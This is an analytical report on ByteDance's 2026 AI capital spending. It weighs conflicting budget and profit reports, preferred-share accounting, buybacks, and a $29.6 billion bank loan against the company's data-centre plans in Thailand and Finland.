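The Board of Investment gave no timetable for the $25 billion, but ByteDance's earlier plans in Thailand suggest a slow pace. In January 2025, the board approved a $3.76 billion data hosting project that was due to start operating in 2026, according to The Star's *TikTok to invest $3.8 billion in Thailand data hosting project* (2025). ByteDance later expanded that commitment to about $8.8 billion over five years, according to The Next Web's *Thailand approves $29bn in projects* (2026). The Next Web called the new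 approvals the start of a "multi-year delivery cycle" and expected visible progress over the following 18 to 36 months, though ByteDance may have a different schedule.

The table shows how much of the $25 billion ByteDance would spend in 2026 if it started in early May and spent at an even pace.

| Time taken to spend $25 billion | Part falling in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 18 months | $11 billion |
| 3 years | $6 billion |
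| 5 years | $3 billion |

Assuming an even pace probably overstates early spending on a project that has only just won approval, at least if it needs new buildings. But a company can install servers quickly once it has the chips and a powered building to put them in, and most of the Thai money seems to be for servers. On the same day, the Board of Investment approved a 134-megawatt data centre by Bridge Data Centres for $746 million and a 200-megawatt one by a subsidiary of the Emirati developer DAMAC for $1.4 billion, or between $5.6 million and $7 million per megawatt. At those prices, $25 billion would pay for roughly 3.6 to 4.5 gigawatts of data centres, approaching the total that ByteDance is thought to use in China. TikTok is much more likely to be filling less space with expensive equipment.

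So ByteDance could spend a large part of the money early, or it could spend much less than $25 billion. Chaiyaporn (2026), in *AI Data Centres in Thailand*, warned that headline investment figures there don't always mean a company has started building. In November, Thai officials asked the developers of 49 data centre projects to consider a voluntary pause over concerns about power and water, according to EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026). It isn't clear whether TikTok's project is one of them.

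The Finnish projects are much smaller. TikTok is putting €1 billion into a data centre in Kouvola, which it expected to open by the end of 2026. It is putting another €1 billion (about $1.16 billion) into one in Lahti, which it expected to have running by 2027. Tech Wire Asia (2026) gives the Lahti site an initial capacity of 50 megawatts, expandable to 128, and describes the site as part of a €12 billion European programme for storing user data.

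The Kouvola investment can't be entirely a 2026 expense, because Finland's defence ministry approved it in 2024. Some of the money may not be ByteDance's capital expenditure. A Finnish minister referred to TikTok as the tenant of a local property developer, according to BusinessWorld's *TikTok to build a second billion-euro data center in Finland* (2026). TechRepublic's *TikTok Invests $1.16 Billion in New Finland Facility to Localize European Data* (2026) reports that the mayor of Lahti said a main tenant agreement was in place there. If the developer pays for the building and TikTok pays rent, the €1 billion may include rent or the developer's costs as well as ByteDance's equipment.

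Suppose, very generously, that the South China Morning Post's budget was for China alone, that ByteDance spends the Thai money over just 18 months and that all the Finnish money falls in 2026. The worldwide total would be about $43 billion, still $16 billion below the bottom of Bloomberg's range. Unreported foreign projects could make up the difference, but they would have to be very large.

The dates also count against Thailand as an explanation for the gap. ByteDance must have applied for approval before 6 May, so it already knew about the project when Feng published. If the 200 billion yuan budget was worldwide, it should already have included ByteDance's planned 2026 spending there.

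### Sources with different views of the company

Feng's sources knew how ByteDance was dividing its chip budget and how memory was affecting its costs, so they may work in procurement or budgeting. Bloomberg's sources knew how the company meant to fund the expansion and what it might spend in 2027, so they may be senior people who discuss strategy, or their advisers. These are guesses based on the contents of the two stories, since neither newsroom described its sources' jobs.

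Their motives may also have differed. A story about buying more Chinese chips would please the Chinese government. A story about $70 billion would suggest to chip suppliers that they should reserve scarce stock for ByteDance, and to lenders that it would need money. ByteDance started raising a $20 billion loan in July, according to 凤凰网, though nothing connects the loan to the May story. An insider who disliked the larger plan could equally have leaked it to try to stop it.

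This explanation would work for almost any two numbers, and it doesn't tell us which figure to use. It is most helpful when combined with the idea that one figure is a budget and the other a proposal, because the staff who carry out an existing budget may not know that its replacement is being discussed. A later story that identified one source as involved in procurement and another as involved in planning would make this more than a guess.

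### Which explanation is most likely?

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that ByteDance had a working budget of a little over 200 billion yuan and a proposal to at least double it. This matches the wording of both reports and doesn't require a sudden decision in mid-May or a tenfold rise in some uncounted kind of spending. It has perhaps a two-in-three chance of being right. If it is wrong, ByteDance had most likely already replaced the budget by 27 May, and Feng's sources may have been describing a plan that was several weeks old.

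A difference in scope may well account for a few billion dollars of the gap, whichever of these is right. Large new leases could make that amount much larger, and they are the most likely reason this estimate would be badly wrong.

If ByteDance was weighing a proposal, the midpoint of the two figures, about $50 billion, isn't necessarily the best forecast. The company could have rejected the proposal and stayed near $30 billion, or approved it but been unable to get enough chips and powered buildings before the end of the year.

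## How much profit does ByteDance make?

Reported figures for ByteDance's 2025 net profit range from about $9 billion to about $50 billion. Bloomberg used the highest figure in its May story, which reported that ByteDance would pay for much of its expansion out of that profit.

### Three figures for one year

The $50 billion figure dates from 19 December 2025, when Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with ByteDance's finances, that the company had made about $40 billion in profit in the first three quarters and was on track for roughly $50 billion over the year (Bloomberg Law, *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025*, 2025). The full-year figure was a forecast, and it looked cautious, because ByteDance needed only about $10 billion in the last quarter after averaging more than $13 billion a quarter in the first three.

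On 20 April 2026, several Chinese outlets reported that net profit had instead fallen by more than 70% in 2025. In *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, Lv (2026) estimated from a 2024 profit of $33 billion that ByteDance had probably made about $9 billion. Lv and Yang, in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, each cited one source. Both reported that revenue rose about 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad. Such close agreement on the same day suggests that the stories share an origin, so the number of outlets adds little to the evidence. They may have drawn on something ByteDance sent to its investors, since Yang also describes what the company had told shareholders about its plans for 2026.

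The Information reported the third figure in September, in a story on ByteDance's results for the first half of 2026. Its sources said that net profit *rose* 27% in 2025, to $42 billion, on revenue of about $200 billion, according to IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026).

| Date | Outlet | Net profit for 2025 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Bloomberg | About $50 billion | Forecast, based on nine months' results |
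| April 2026 | Yicai and other Chinese outlets | Down more than 70%, or about $9 billion | Reported result; Yicai calculated the dollar amount |
| September 2026 | The Information | $42 billion, up 27% | Reported result |

The April and September reports differ greatly on profit but agree on revenue. ByteDance earned about a quarter of its revenue abroad in 2024, so growth of 20% in China and 50% abroad would raise total revenue by 27.5%, close to the 29% that The Information reported. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts 2024 revenue at $155 billion, and 27.5% growth would bring that to $198 billion. (Sacra's own 2025 estimate is lower, at $186 billion, and doesn't fit either report.) Both sets of sources therefore seem to have started from similar revenue figures, and the disagreement about profit must come from the costs that each one subtracted.

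Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin, gave much the same explanation on the record. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026), Li said that the fall came mainly from changes in preferred-share and option costs, which did not reflect the company's actual operations, and that revenue and profit both grew when those costs were excluded. The Standard reports that Li described the 70% fall as a figure under international accounting standards. In its account, Li also named rising investment in new businesses as a cause but did not say which cause was the largest.

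Li acknowledged that ByteDance's operating profit margin fell in the second half of 2025 because e-commerce on Douyin grew more slowly and new businesses cost more, but said the drop was smaller than reported. Li gave no amounts and had an obvious interest in making the year look good. Five months later, though, The Information reported a 27% rise based on its own sources, which supports the claim that profit grew.

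### Why a higher valuation can wipe out profit

Young technology companies often raise money by selling redeemable preferred shares. The investors can usually convert these into ordinary shares if the company lists on a stock exchange, and can demand their money back if it fails to list by an agreed date. Because the company might have to pay, international accounting standards generally treat the shares as a debt, and companies commonly record that debt at the current value of the shares. This has an odd effect when the company does well:

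1. Investors pay $1 billion for preferred shares equal to 10% of a company worth $10 billion. The company records $1 billion of cash and $1 billion of debt.
2. A year later, the company is worth $15 billion. The investors' shares are now worth $1.5 billion, so the recorded debt grows by $0.5 billion.
3. The company charges that $0.5 billion against its profit. If its business earned $0.4 billion that year, its accounts show a net loss of $0.1 billion.
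4. No cash leaves the company. It has exactly as much money to spend as it would have had if its valuation had stayed at $10 billion.

If the company then lists, the preferred shares become ordinary shares and the debt disappears without anyone paying it. The charge still matters to ordinary shareholders, because it tracks how much of the company's value belongs to the preferred shareholders. The company would also have to pay cash if those investors asked for their money back. But the terms usually promise them roughly what they paid plus interest, so investors whose shares have risen a lot have little reason to ask.

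The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi is the best-known example. Its 2018 prospectus for a Hong Kong listing showed an operating profit of 12.2 billion yuan for 2017 but a net loss of 43.9 billion, mostly because of a 54.1 billion yuan charge for the rising value of its preferred shares. Without that charge, Xiaomi would have reported a profit of about 10.2 billion yuan. The company's own adjusted profit was only 5.4 billion because it also excluded 5.7 billion yuan of investment gains and added back 0.9 billion of share awards to staff. Adjusted profit therefore depends on which items a company chooses to adjust.

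ByteDance's valuation rose by about $165 billion between March and November 2025, according to Sacra. It was about $315 billion in March, when the company bought back shares, a little over $330 billion in August and $480 billion in November.

The gap between The Information's $42 billion and Yicai's $9 billion is $33 billion, a fifth of the $165 billion rise in ByteDance's valuation. If redeemable preferred shares made up about a fifth of the company, the higher valuation could explain the whole gap. ByteDance has said that global institutional investors own around 60% of it, so a fifth is quite possible. If all of that 60% were redeemable, the charge would have been about $99 billion and ByteDance would have reported a large loss. Perhaps much of the outside stake is in ordinary shares, or the accounts used a year-end value well below $480 billion, since accountants don't have to adopt the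 price that one buyer pays for a small stake.

Option costs, the other item Li named, are harder to dismiss. Options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, and a company records their estimated value as a pay expense even though it spends no cash at that point. But ByteDance regularly buys shares back from its employees, which does use cash, so leaving out option costs can make the company look somewhat richer than it is.

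Yicai's $9 billion also has a questionable starting point. Lv used a 2024 profit of $33 billion, which matches the figure implied by The Information's 27% rise to $42 billion. If the $42 billion leaves out preferred-share charges, the $33 billion probably does too. But the 70% fall compares two figures under international standards. Under those standards, any preferred-share charge in 2024 would put that year's profit below $33 billion, and a 70% fall from there would leave less than $9 billion for 2025.

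### Could AI spending have caused the fall?

In April, Caixin's *ByteDance's Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026) attributed the fall in profit to AI spending, and Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026) repeated that explanation for readers outside China. Lv's source cited computing power, infrastructure construction and research in the second half of the year, and Yang's cited AI chips, model development and computing infrastructure.

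Spending on chips and buildings reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. ByteDance reportedly spent about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2025, and the table shows how much of that could have been deducted from that year's profit.

| Useful life | Equipment enters use evenly through the year | All equipment in use from 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) | 50 billion yuan ($6.9 billion) |
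| 4 years | 19 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) | 38 billion yuan ($5.2 billion) |
| 5 years | 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) | 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) |
| 6 years | 13 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) | 25 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) |

The left-hand column is more realistic, but even it may be too high if ByteDance bought most heavily in the second half, as the Chinese reports suggest. Equipment bought in 2024 adds a little to the increase. If ByteDance spent 80 billion yuan that year, as Zheshang Securities estimates, and the equipment lasts five years, depreciation on it would have risen from about 8 billion yuan in 2024 to 16 billion in 2025, its first full year. Total depreciation would then have grown by about 23 billion yuan, or $3 billion, from 2024 to 2025.

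Profit fell by $24 billion, from $33 billion to $9 billion. Even the harshest case in the table, which assumes three-year server lives and every server running from New Year's Day, accounts for less than a third of that. The full shortfall is larger because revenue grew by more than a quarter. If profit had grown in line with revenue, it would have reached about $42 billion, which is about $33 billion more than the actual figure.

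Running costs, such as researchers' pay and short-term rental of computing power, are deducted from profit immediately and could reduce it much more. For AI to explain the fall in profit, these costs would have had to grow by roughly $17 billion to $30 billion in one year. The upper end of that range is well above the total ByteDance reportedly spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

The timing makes this even less believable. If Bloomberg's sources were right that ByteDance had made $40 billion by the end of September, it must have lost $31 billion in the last three months to finish the year at $9 billion. Its revenue in that quarter was probably about $55 billion, so its costs must have more than doubled from the previous quarter. Hiring researchers and renting servers could not produce a loss that large in three months, but a revaluation of preferred shares after the November deal could do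 so on paper.

AI spending surely reduced ByteDance's profit in 2025, as Li more or less admitted when discussing the second half of the year. But the reduction was probably a few billion dollars, and the 70% fall came mostly from how the company accounts for its own shares.

### The first half of 2026

AI is a much better explanation for the fall in ByteDance's profit in the first half of 2026. Three people with knowledge of the results told The Information that net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion, while revenue rose around 30%. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) puts that revenue at $120 billion and reports that TikTok's international advertising and e-commerce gave it a major boost.

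ByteDance was therefore slightly larger by revenue than Meta, which took in $117 billion over the same six months, according to 董, in *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. (The Hong Kong newspaper behind 信報's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%* mistakenly set Meta's half-year figure against ByteDance's revenue for the whole of 2025.)

ByteDance's net profit margin, or net profit as a share of revenue, was about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, down from 21% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). 东方财富网's *字节跳动被曝上半年因AI投资致净利同比下滑 净利润率降至16.7%* (2026) gives the same three margins and says that ByteDance did not respond to the report. Dividing $20 billion in profit by $120 billion in revenue also gives 16.7%, so the margin may have been calculated from those amounts and doesn't confirm them. Both amounts are rounded, and the true margin could be anywhere from about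 16% to 17%.

The series skips 2025, but The Information's other figures can fill the gap. Profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion, so it was between about $20 billion and $22 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue grew 30% to $120 billion, so it was about $92 billion in the first half of 2025, close to the $91 billion total of Sacra's figures for the two quarters. Subtracting these first-half figures from the full-year totals gives profit and revenue for the second half.

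| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | | 26% (reported) |
| 2024 | $155 billion | $33 billion | 21% (reported) |
| First half of 2025 | $92 billion | $20–22 billion | 22–24% (calculated) |
| Second half of 2025 | $108 billion | $20–22 billion | 19–20% (calculated) |
| First half of 2026 | $120 billion | $20 billion | 16.7% (reported) |

On these figures, ByteDance has made about the same profit in each of three consecutive half-years while its revenue grew by 30%. Its profit margin started to slip in the second half of 2025, as Li said. The margin had also dropped sharply between 2023 and 2024, before the largest AI budgets, so AI spending can't be the only thing reducing it.

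The $20 billion is probably before preferred-share charges, though The Information's summary is unclear on this. 董 cites an estimate from CapLight, which tracks trading in private companies' shares, that ByteDance was worth $630 billion by September 2026, $150 billion more than in November 2025. If preferred shares still made up a fifth of the company, that rise would have led to a $30 billion charge, enough to turn the half-year's profit into a loss. Some of the rise may have come after June, but the charge on even half of it would have wiped out most of the profit.

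If profit had kept pace with revenue, ByteDance would have made $26 billion to $29 billion in the first half of 2026, which is $6 billion to $9 billion more than it did. Depreciation could explain part of the shortfall. If ByteDance bought equipment at an even pace and depreciated it over five years, depreciation would have been about $2.4 billion higher than a year earlier at the 200 billion yuan spending rate reported by the South China Morning Post, and about $3.4 billion higher at the 475 billion yuan rate that matches Bloomberg's headline. Although the two budgets differ by $40 billion, they would change this half-year's profit by amounts only about $1 billion apart, so the drop in profit doesn't help show which budget ByteDance was following.

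The rest of the $6 billion to $9 billion must have gone on costs that ByteDance records as expenses immediately. Research is very likely one of them. Zhang Yiming told an internal meeting in July that the company would not use distillation, the cheaper method of training its models on the output of leading American ones, even if this left it behind its Chinese rivals for a while. Some of the money was not for AI. Yang reported that ByteDance expected higher compliance costs overseas in 2026, and The Standard said the new joint venture for TikTok's American data security would also strain margins.

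### How firm is the $50 billion?

Operating cash flow would be the best guide to what ByteDance can afford, but no news outlet has reported it. The closest substitute is net profit before preferred-share charges, which understates incoming cash by at least the amount of depreciation. The profit figure of $9 billion or less is nearly useless for this purpose, because a company could report it and still have $40 billion or more to spend.

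That leaves The Information's $42 billion and Bloomberg's $50 billion, which are hard to reconcile. If both outlets were using the same measure, ByteDance made $20 billion to $22 billion in the first half of 2025 and $40 billion by the end of September. It would have earned $18 billion to $20 billion in the third quarter, almost as much as in the previous six months, and only $2 billion in the fourth. The revenue figures show no such swing.

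Bloomberg's sources may have used a measure that gives a higher profit, such as profit before option costs. A difference of $8 billion a year would be plausible for a technology company of ByteDance's size that pays many of its staff partly in options. It is also possible that one set of sources was wrong. Bloomberg was still using roughly $50 billion in May, when ByteDance's finance staff would have known the full-year result, but its reporters may have either checked the number again or reused their own forecast. Sacra also gives about $50 billion for the year, but it cites the same $40 billion for the first three quarters, so it isn't independent confirmation.

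The $42 billion figure is the better one to use because it covers a finished year, comes from three people who had seen the results, and fits the revenue and margins reported for the periods before and after. ByteDance's 2025 profit was therefore probably about $8 billion less than the amount Bloomberg described. If profit continues at the pace of the first half, it would be about $40 billion in 2026.

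## Could profits pay for the spending?

ByteDance's profit would comfortably cover $30 billion of capital spending in 2026, but not $70 billion. Bloomberg's sources said only that 2025 profit would pay for "much of" the spending. Their profit figure of $50 billion would cover 71% of $70 billion, and the better estimate of $42 billion would cover 60%, so "much of" is fair with either figure.

The claim is weaker if taken literally, though, because ByteDance can spend its 2025 profit on servers in 2026 only if it still has the cash, and it had already spent about $25 billion on capex in 2025. A $50 billion profit, plus roughly $5 billion of depreciation and minus that capex, leaves $30 billion, less than half of $70 billion. A $42 billion profit leaves only $22 billion. Share buybacks during the year would have reduced both amounts. Bloomberg's sources may have meant, more loosely, that ByteDance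 earns around $50 billion a year and can put most of it into data centres.

### Surplus or shortfall in 2026

The table uses that looser reading and two assumed figures for ByteDance's 2026 profit: $50 billion, which matches Bloomberg's figure for 2025, and $40 billion, which is double the reported profit for the first half of 2026.

| $ billion | Spends 30, earns 50 | Spends 30, earns 40 | Spends 70, earns 50 | Spends 70, earns 40 |
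|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit minus capex | +20 | +10 | −20 | −30 |
| After adding back depreciation | +28 | +18 | −10 | −20 |
| After a $6 billion share buyback | +22 | +12 | −16 | −26 |

The second row adds back estimated depreciation of $8 billion at the lower rate of spending and $10 billion at the higher one. The estimates assume that servers last five years, that ByteDance buys them at an even pace, and that depreciation for the year is double that of the first half. They exclude anything bought before 2024.

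Depreciation will probably be higher in the second half than in the first, as more servers come into use. The increase would lower profit but would be added back in full when calculating cash, so the cash available wouldn't change.

With $40 billion of profit, ByteDance could pay for about $43 billion of capex and the buyback without borrowing or using savings. With $50 billion, it could pay for about $53 billion. Both amounts are below $59 billion, the bottom of the range that Bloomberg's sources discussed.

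The table leaves out employee share options because nobody has reported their cost or how much ByteDance spends buying back shares from staff.

ByteDance may be able to cover a shortfall for the year with cash from earlier years. Its cash balance isn't public, but the reported figures allow a rough guess. In 2024 it made about $33 billion and, by Zheshang Securities' estimate, spent about $11 billion on capex. Adding back a little depreciation leaves about $23 billion, and the $22 billion left from 2025 brings the total to $45 billion, more than the largest shortfall in the table. Some of this money has certainly gone on buybacks, and some may have gone on acquisitions or stakes in other companies, so $45 billion is a rough upper limit on the cash left from those two years.

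### Buybacks and the sale of Moonton

The $6 billion buyback in the table is one of ByteDance's better-documented financial figures because it comes from a letter to shareholders. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* reports that the company plans to buy back up to $6 billion of shares from investors. The price is $241.35 a share, up from $200.41 a year earlier, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*. At that price, $6 billion would buy about 1.5% of the company.

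ByteDance may end up spending less than that in 2026. The plan became public only in November, so some of the payments could fall in 2027. Investors may also decline to sell, since one estimate in September put the company's value at $630 billion, above the $400 billion the offer is based on.

ByteDance often runs separate buybacks for its staff. In October it offered current and former employees the same $241.35 a share, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026), which relays an internal letter. The total cost is unknown, but at this price each 1% of the company costs about $4 billion. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in August 2025 that ByteDance was preparing a buyback at $200.41 a share, about six months after one at $189.90.

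Under the October letter, employees can sell all their vested shares from performance awards made before 2026, but only 55% of those from newer awards, with another 15 percentage points becoming available each year. This limit delays some of ByteDance's payments, although the company may care more about retaining employees.

Outside investors could make a much larger claim on ByteDance's cash. The company must either go public by a set deadline or let them sell back their entire stakes, and it has proposed moving that deadline to December 2030, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026). Global institutions own around 60% of ByteDance, a stake worth $240 billion at the buyback price. The price ByteDance would have to pay them isn't public and could be far lower. Even so, buying back a tenth of their shares at $241.35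 would cost $24 billion, so the delay could matter more to ByteDance's building plans than the buyback does.

ByteDance has also received, or will soon receive, money from selling a business. In March 2026 the Saudi company Savvy Games Group agreed to buy all of Moonton, a Shanghai games studio, from ByteDance for more than $6 billion, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. 丁 presents the deal as part of a retreat from secondary businesses to concentrate on AI. The one-time proceeds would roughly cover the investor buyback, but less than a tenth of a $70 billion budget.

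ByteDance agreed to the sale two months before the May reports, when the last reported budget was still 160 billion yuan. With a budget of about $23 billion and a profit of around $40 billion, it had no urgent need for another $6 billion. The sale is therefore weak evidence of whether ByteDance could afford the larger budget. If the sale was completed by June, the first-half profit may also include any gain on it, and doubling that profit would then overstate the full-year figure.

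### Why cash in China may not pay for data centres abroad

The table treats all of ByteDance's money as one pool, but much of its profit is in yuan inside China, where the government controls how companies move capital abroad.

Companies in China can generally convert yuan into dollars to pay for imports, so ByteDance can use profit earned there to buy foreign chips for a Chinese data centre if both governments permit the sale. It can also buy Chinese chips, which were taking a growing share of its budget. Using that profit to build a data centre in Thailand is harder, because sending capital abroad for an investment requires official registration and often approval.

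A Chinese subsidiary could instead pay its profit to a foreign parent company as a dividend. China normally taxes such dividends at 10%, or 5% for some companies that hold their Chinese business through Hong Kong, so moving $10 billion could cost $500 million to $1 billion. Borrowing $10 billion abroad at, say, 4.5% would cost $450 million a year, less whatever the company earned on the yuan it kept in China. A loan can be cheaper for a year or two, even for a company with plenty of cash, but ByteDance would still owe the tax if it later used Chinese profit to repay the loan.

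ByteDance earned more than 30% of its revenue abroad in 2025, according to Zhang (2026). If profit splits the same way, about $12 billion of a $40 billion profit would come from abroad. That estimate is probably too high, because ByteDance has been expanding TikTok's shopping business quickly and expected higher compliance costs overseas.

ByteDance might need more than that $12 billion outside China in 2026. Its project in Thailand could take $3 billion to $11 billion, depending on how quickly it spends the money, and the Finnish data centres might take another $1 billion. International investors will presumably want dollars for their shares, which would add $6 billion. The total is $10 billion to $18 billion, before any equipment in Malaysia or elsewhere. The money from Moonton would help if the buyer paid it outside China, but ByteDance could still run short of dollars abroad in a year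 when its worldwide profit was well above its capex.

Kuaishou, ByteDance's main Chinese rival in short video, sold $1.5 billion of dollar bonds in January 2026, along with about $500 million of yuan bonds issued outside China. 丁 reports that the company gave building up its cash reserves abroad for international expansion as one reason for borrowing.

### The loans of 2024 and 2026

ByteDance had borrowed abroad on a large scale before its AI budget became so big. In September 2024 it was seeking a $9.5 billion loan organised by Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, according to Reuters' *ByteDance taps banks for $9.5 billion Asia dollar corporate loan, sources say* (2024). Banks offered more than it had asked for, and the company was preparing to finalise a $10.8 billion loan, according to CEO Insights Asia's *ByteDance Secures Record $10.8 Billion Corporate Loan in Asia's History*. It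 was the biggest dollar loan to a company in Asia outside Japan.

ByteDance planned to use part of the loan to replace an existing $5 billion one, according to earlier Bloomberg reporting cited by Li, Tham and colleagues in *ByteDance taps banks for $9.5 bln Asia dollar corporate loan, sources say*. If it replaced the whole $5 billion, its debt grew by only $5.8 billion.

On 24 June 2026, four weeks after the $70 billion story, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026) reported that the company was again in early talks with banks, this time for a loan that would be entirely new money. Bloomberg's sources didn't know how ByteDance would use it.

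By 3 September the loan had grown to $29.6 billion. Banks had offered more than $30 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026), so ByteDance accepted nearly all of it. The only larger dollar loan in Asia in 2026 was a $40 billion loan to the Japanese investment company SoftBank, 凤凰网 reported. Asian lenders had just had their weakest first half in 16 years, which helps to explain why so many wanted to take part.

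| | 2024 loan | 2026 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount first sought | $9.5 billion | About $20 billion |
| Final amount | $10.8 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Term | Three years, extendable to five | Three years, extendable to five |
| Opening margin over SOFR | 0.85 percentage points | 0.68 percentage points |
| Number of banks | About 20 | 28 |
| Reported purpose | Partly to replace an older loan | General corporate purposes |

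Both loans are syndicated, meaning that a group of banks provides the money. ByteDance pays the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), a benchmark based on the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government debt, plus a margin. The margin on the 2026 loan is among the lowest that any Chinese technology company has paid, according to 丁. Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion* confirms that the older margin of 0.85 points was for the $10.8 billion loan.

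Reports in early September described the loan as agreed but unsigned. 第一财经's *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款* (2026) reported on 3 September that banks were still confirming their shares and that ByteDance had not responded to questions. Four days later, Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026) cited its own source close to the company, who said ByteDance was finalising the loan.

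ByteDance then signed the loan. 信報's *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the signing took place the previous week. 香港商報's *字節跳動傳獲28家銀行逾2300億貸款* (2026) carried the same news on 14 September, which puts the signing in the week of 7 September.

Fifteen Chinese banks provided $18.9 billion, or 64% of the total, and 13 other banks, including HSBC, provided the remaining $10.7 billion. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China lent the most, $3 billion, followed by Bank of China with $2.5 billion. HSBC lent $1.5 billion.

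The yearly interest depends on SOFR, which changes daily:

yearly interest = amount borrowed × (SOFR + 0.68%)

If ByteDance draws the full $29.6 billion and SOFR averages 3%, it would pay about $1.1 billion a year in interest. At 4%, it would pay about $1.4 billion. Either amount is around 3% of a $40 billion profit. The margin accounts for only $200 million of the interest, and the reduction from the 2024 margin saves about $50 million a year. These estimates exclude the banks' fees and any change in the margin if ByteDance extends the loan.

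### Does the loan show that profits fell short?

The loan is almost exactly as large as the $30 billion gap between a $70 billion budget and a $40 billion profit. The June talks began soon after Bloomberg's story, and Caixin's source linked the money to AI. These facts are consistent with ByteDance having adopted the bigger budget and borrowed what profit wouldn't cover, but they don't prove it.

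But the match in size is probably a coincidence. ByteDance asked for about $20 billion and took more because banks offered it. It also signed in September, with fewer than four months of the year left. A three-year loan can also pay for data centres in 2027 and 2028, and ByteDance had reportedly discussed spending $100 billion in 2027.

The other possibility is that ByteDance was profitable and borrowed dollars while it could get them at low interest rates. In 2024 it borrowed $10.8 billion even though its profit was about three times its estimated capex, so a big loan doesn't by itself show that profit has run out. The buyback also supports this explanation. If ByteDance were struggling to pay for its data centres, it would be unlikely to offer investors up to $6 billion two months after signing a loan, unless it needed them to agree to the later listing deadline.

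The low margin doesn't help decide between the two explanations. It suggests that the banks expect ByteDance to repay them, which is reasonable because the loan equals about nine months of profit. But they could be just as confident about a company that spends more than it earns for a year or two and can cut back later. Some of the Chinese banks are also state-owned and may have lent partly to support a national champion in AI.

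The official purpose of the borrowing is "general corporate purposes", standard wording that lets a borrower spend the money on almost anything. Channel Insider reports that people who spoke to Reuters gave a more specific account, saying the money would mainly support ByteDance's AI plans and its projects outside China. It adds that ByteDance has agreed to take capacity in several data centres under construction in Southeast Asia. ByteDance will need dollars to rent and equip them.

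ByteDance was therefore probably short of dollars abroad, whether or not it was short of profit overall. This would be true with either of the May budgets, so the loan is only weak evidence for the larger one. It is still some evidence, because if ByteDance were spending $30 billion a year worldwide, it would have borrowed as much as a full year's capex on top of its profits. That is a lot unless it expected spending to rise steeply before the loan came due.

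### How American companies pay for theirs

It has become fairly common for the largest builders of data centres to spend more than their businesses bring in. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. With $40 billion of profit and $10 billion of depreciation, ByteDance would have an operating cash flow of about $50 billion. Capex of $70 billion would be about 1.4 times that, an ambitious budget that would put ByteDance in the same position as Alphabet and Meta. Capex of $30 billion would be cautious by comparison, at about 60% of operating cash flow.

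ByteDance has fewer ways to cover a funding shortfall than its listed rivals. On 24 August, Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares to invest in AI, and orders exceeded that amount in under an hour, according to 丁. Tencent raised nearly $4.7 billion from bonds in June, partly for AI products and partly to replace old debt. ByteDance could sell bonds or find private investors, but it has no listed shares to sell at short notice, and under its November plan it would buy shares back. If it spent $70 billion in a year, it would have to rely more heavily on its savings and its banks.

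## Is ByteDance spending at the higher rate?

ByteDance is probably spending between $30 billion and $70 billion in 2026. No news outlet seems to have published a new total since May, and the company has neither confirmed nor denied either figure. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from rivals' accounts and the supply of chips.

### Where the $70 billion has reappeared

Most of the stories that repeated the figure were about ByteDance's bank loan. In June, *字节跳动拟寻求200亿美元史上最大海外贷款* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), attributed the figure to the original news agency's "data", a word that makes an anonymous account of a discussion sound like a statistic.

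On 18 August, 中财网's *字节跳动AI扩张获超300亿贷款认购订单* (2026) reported that ByteDance "plans" to raise its capital spending to $70 billion. A day later, 凤凰网's report on the same loan news said the company was still "considering" the increase. In September, 第一财经 also wrote that ByteDance was "considering" spending "as much as" that amount, but Forkast wrote that it had "mapped out plans" for the spending and credited this to Bloomberg's May report. The opening of Bloomberg's story says only that ByteDance was considering and discussing the spending.

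The loan reports had new information about the banks and terms but seem to have reused the spending figure from May as background.

In late August, the rating agency Moody's published a report on Chinese technology companies' spending, which made the number look more authoritative. Moody's took its ByteDance figure from Bloomberg, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. It was therefore relying on the same press report as everyone else, not on the private accounts that rating agencies sometimes see.

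A November report is harder to dismiss. 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said Zhang Yiming told ByteDance's AI staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030. They also described a plan to spend up to $70 billion as central to ByteDance's AI strategy.

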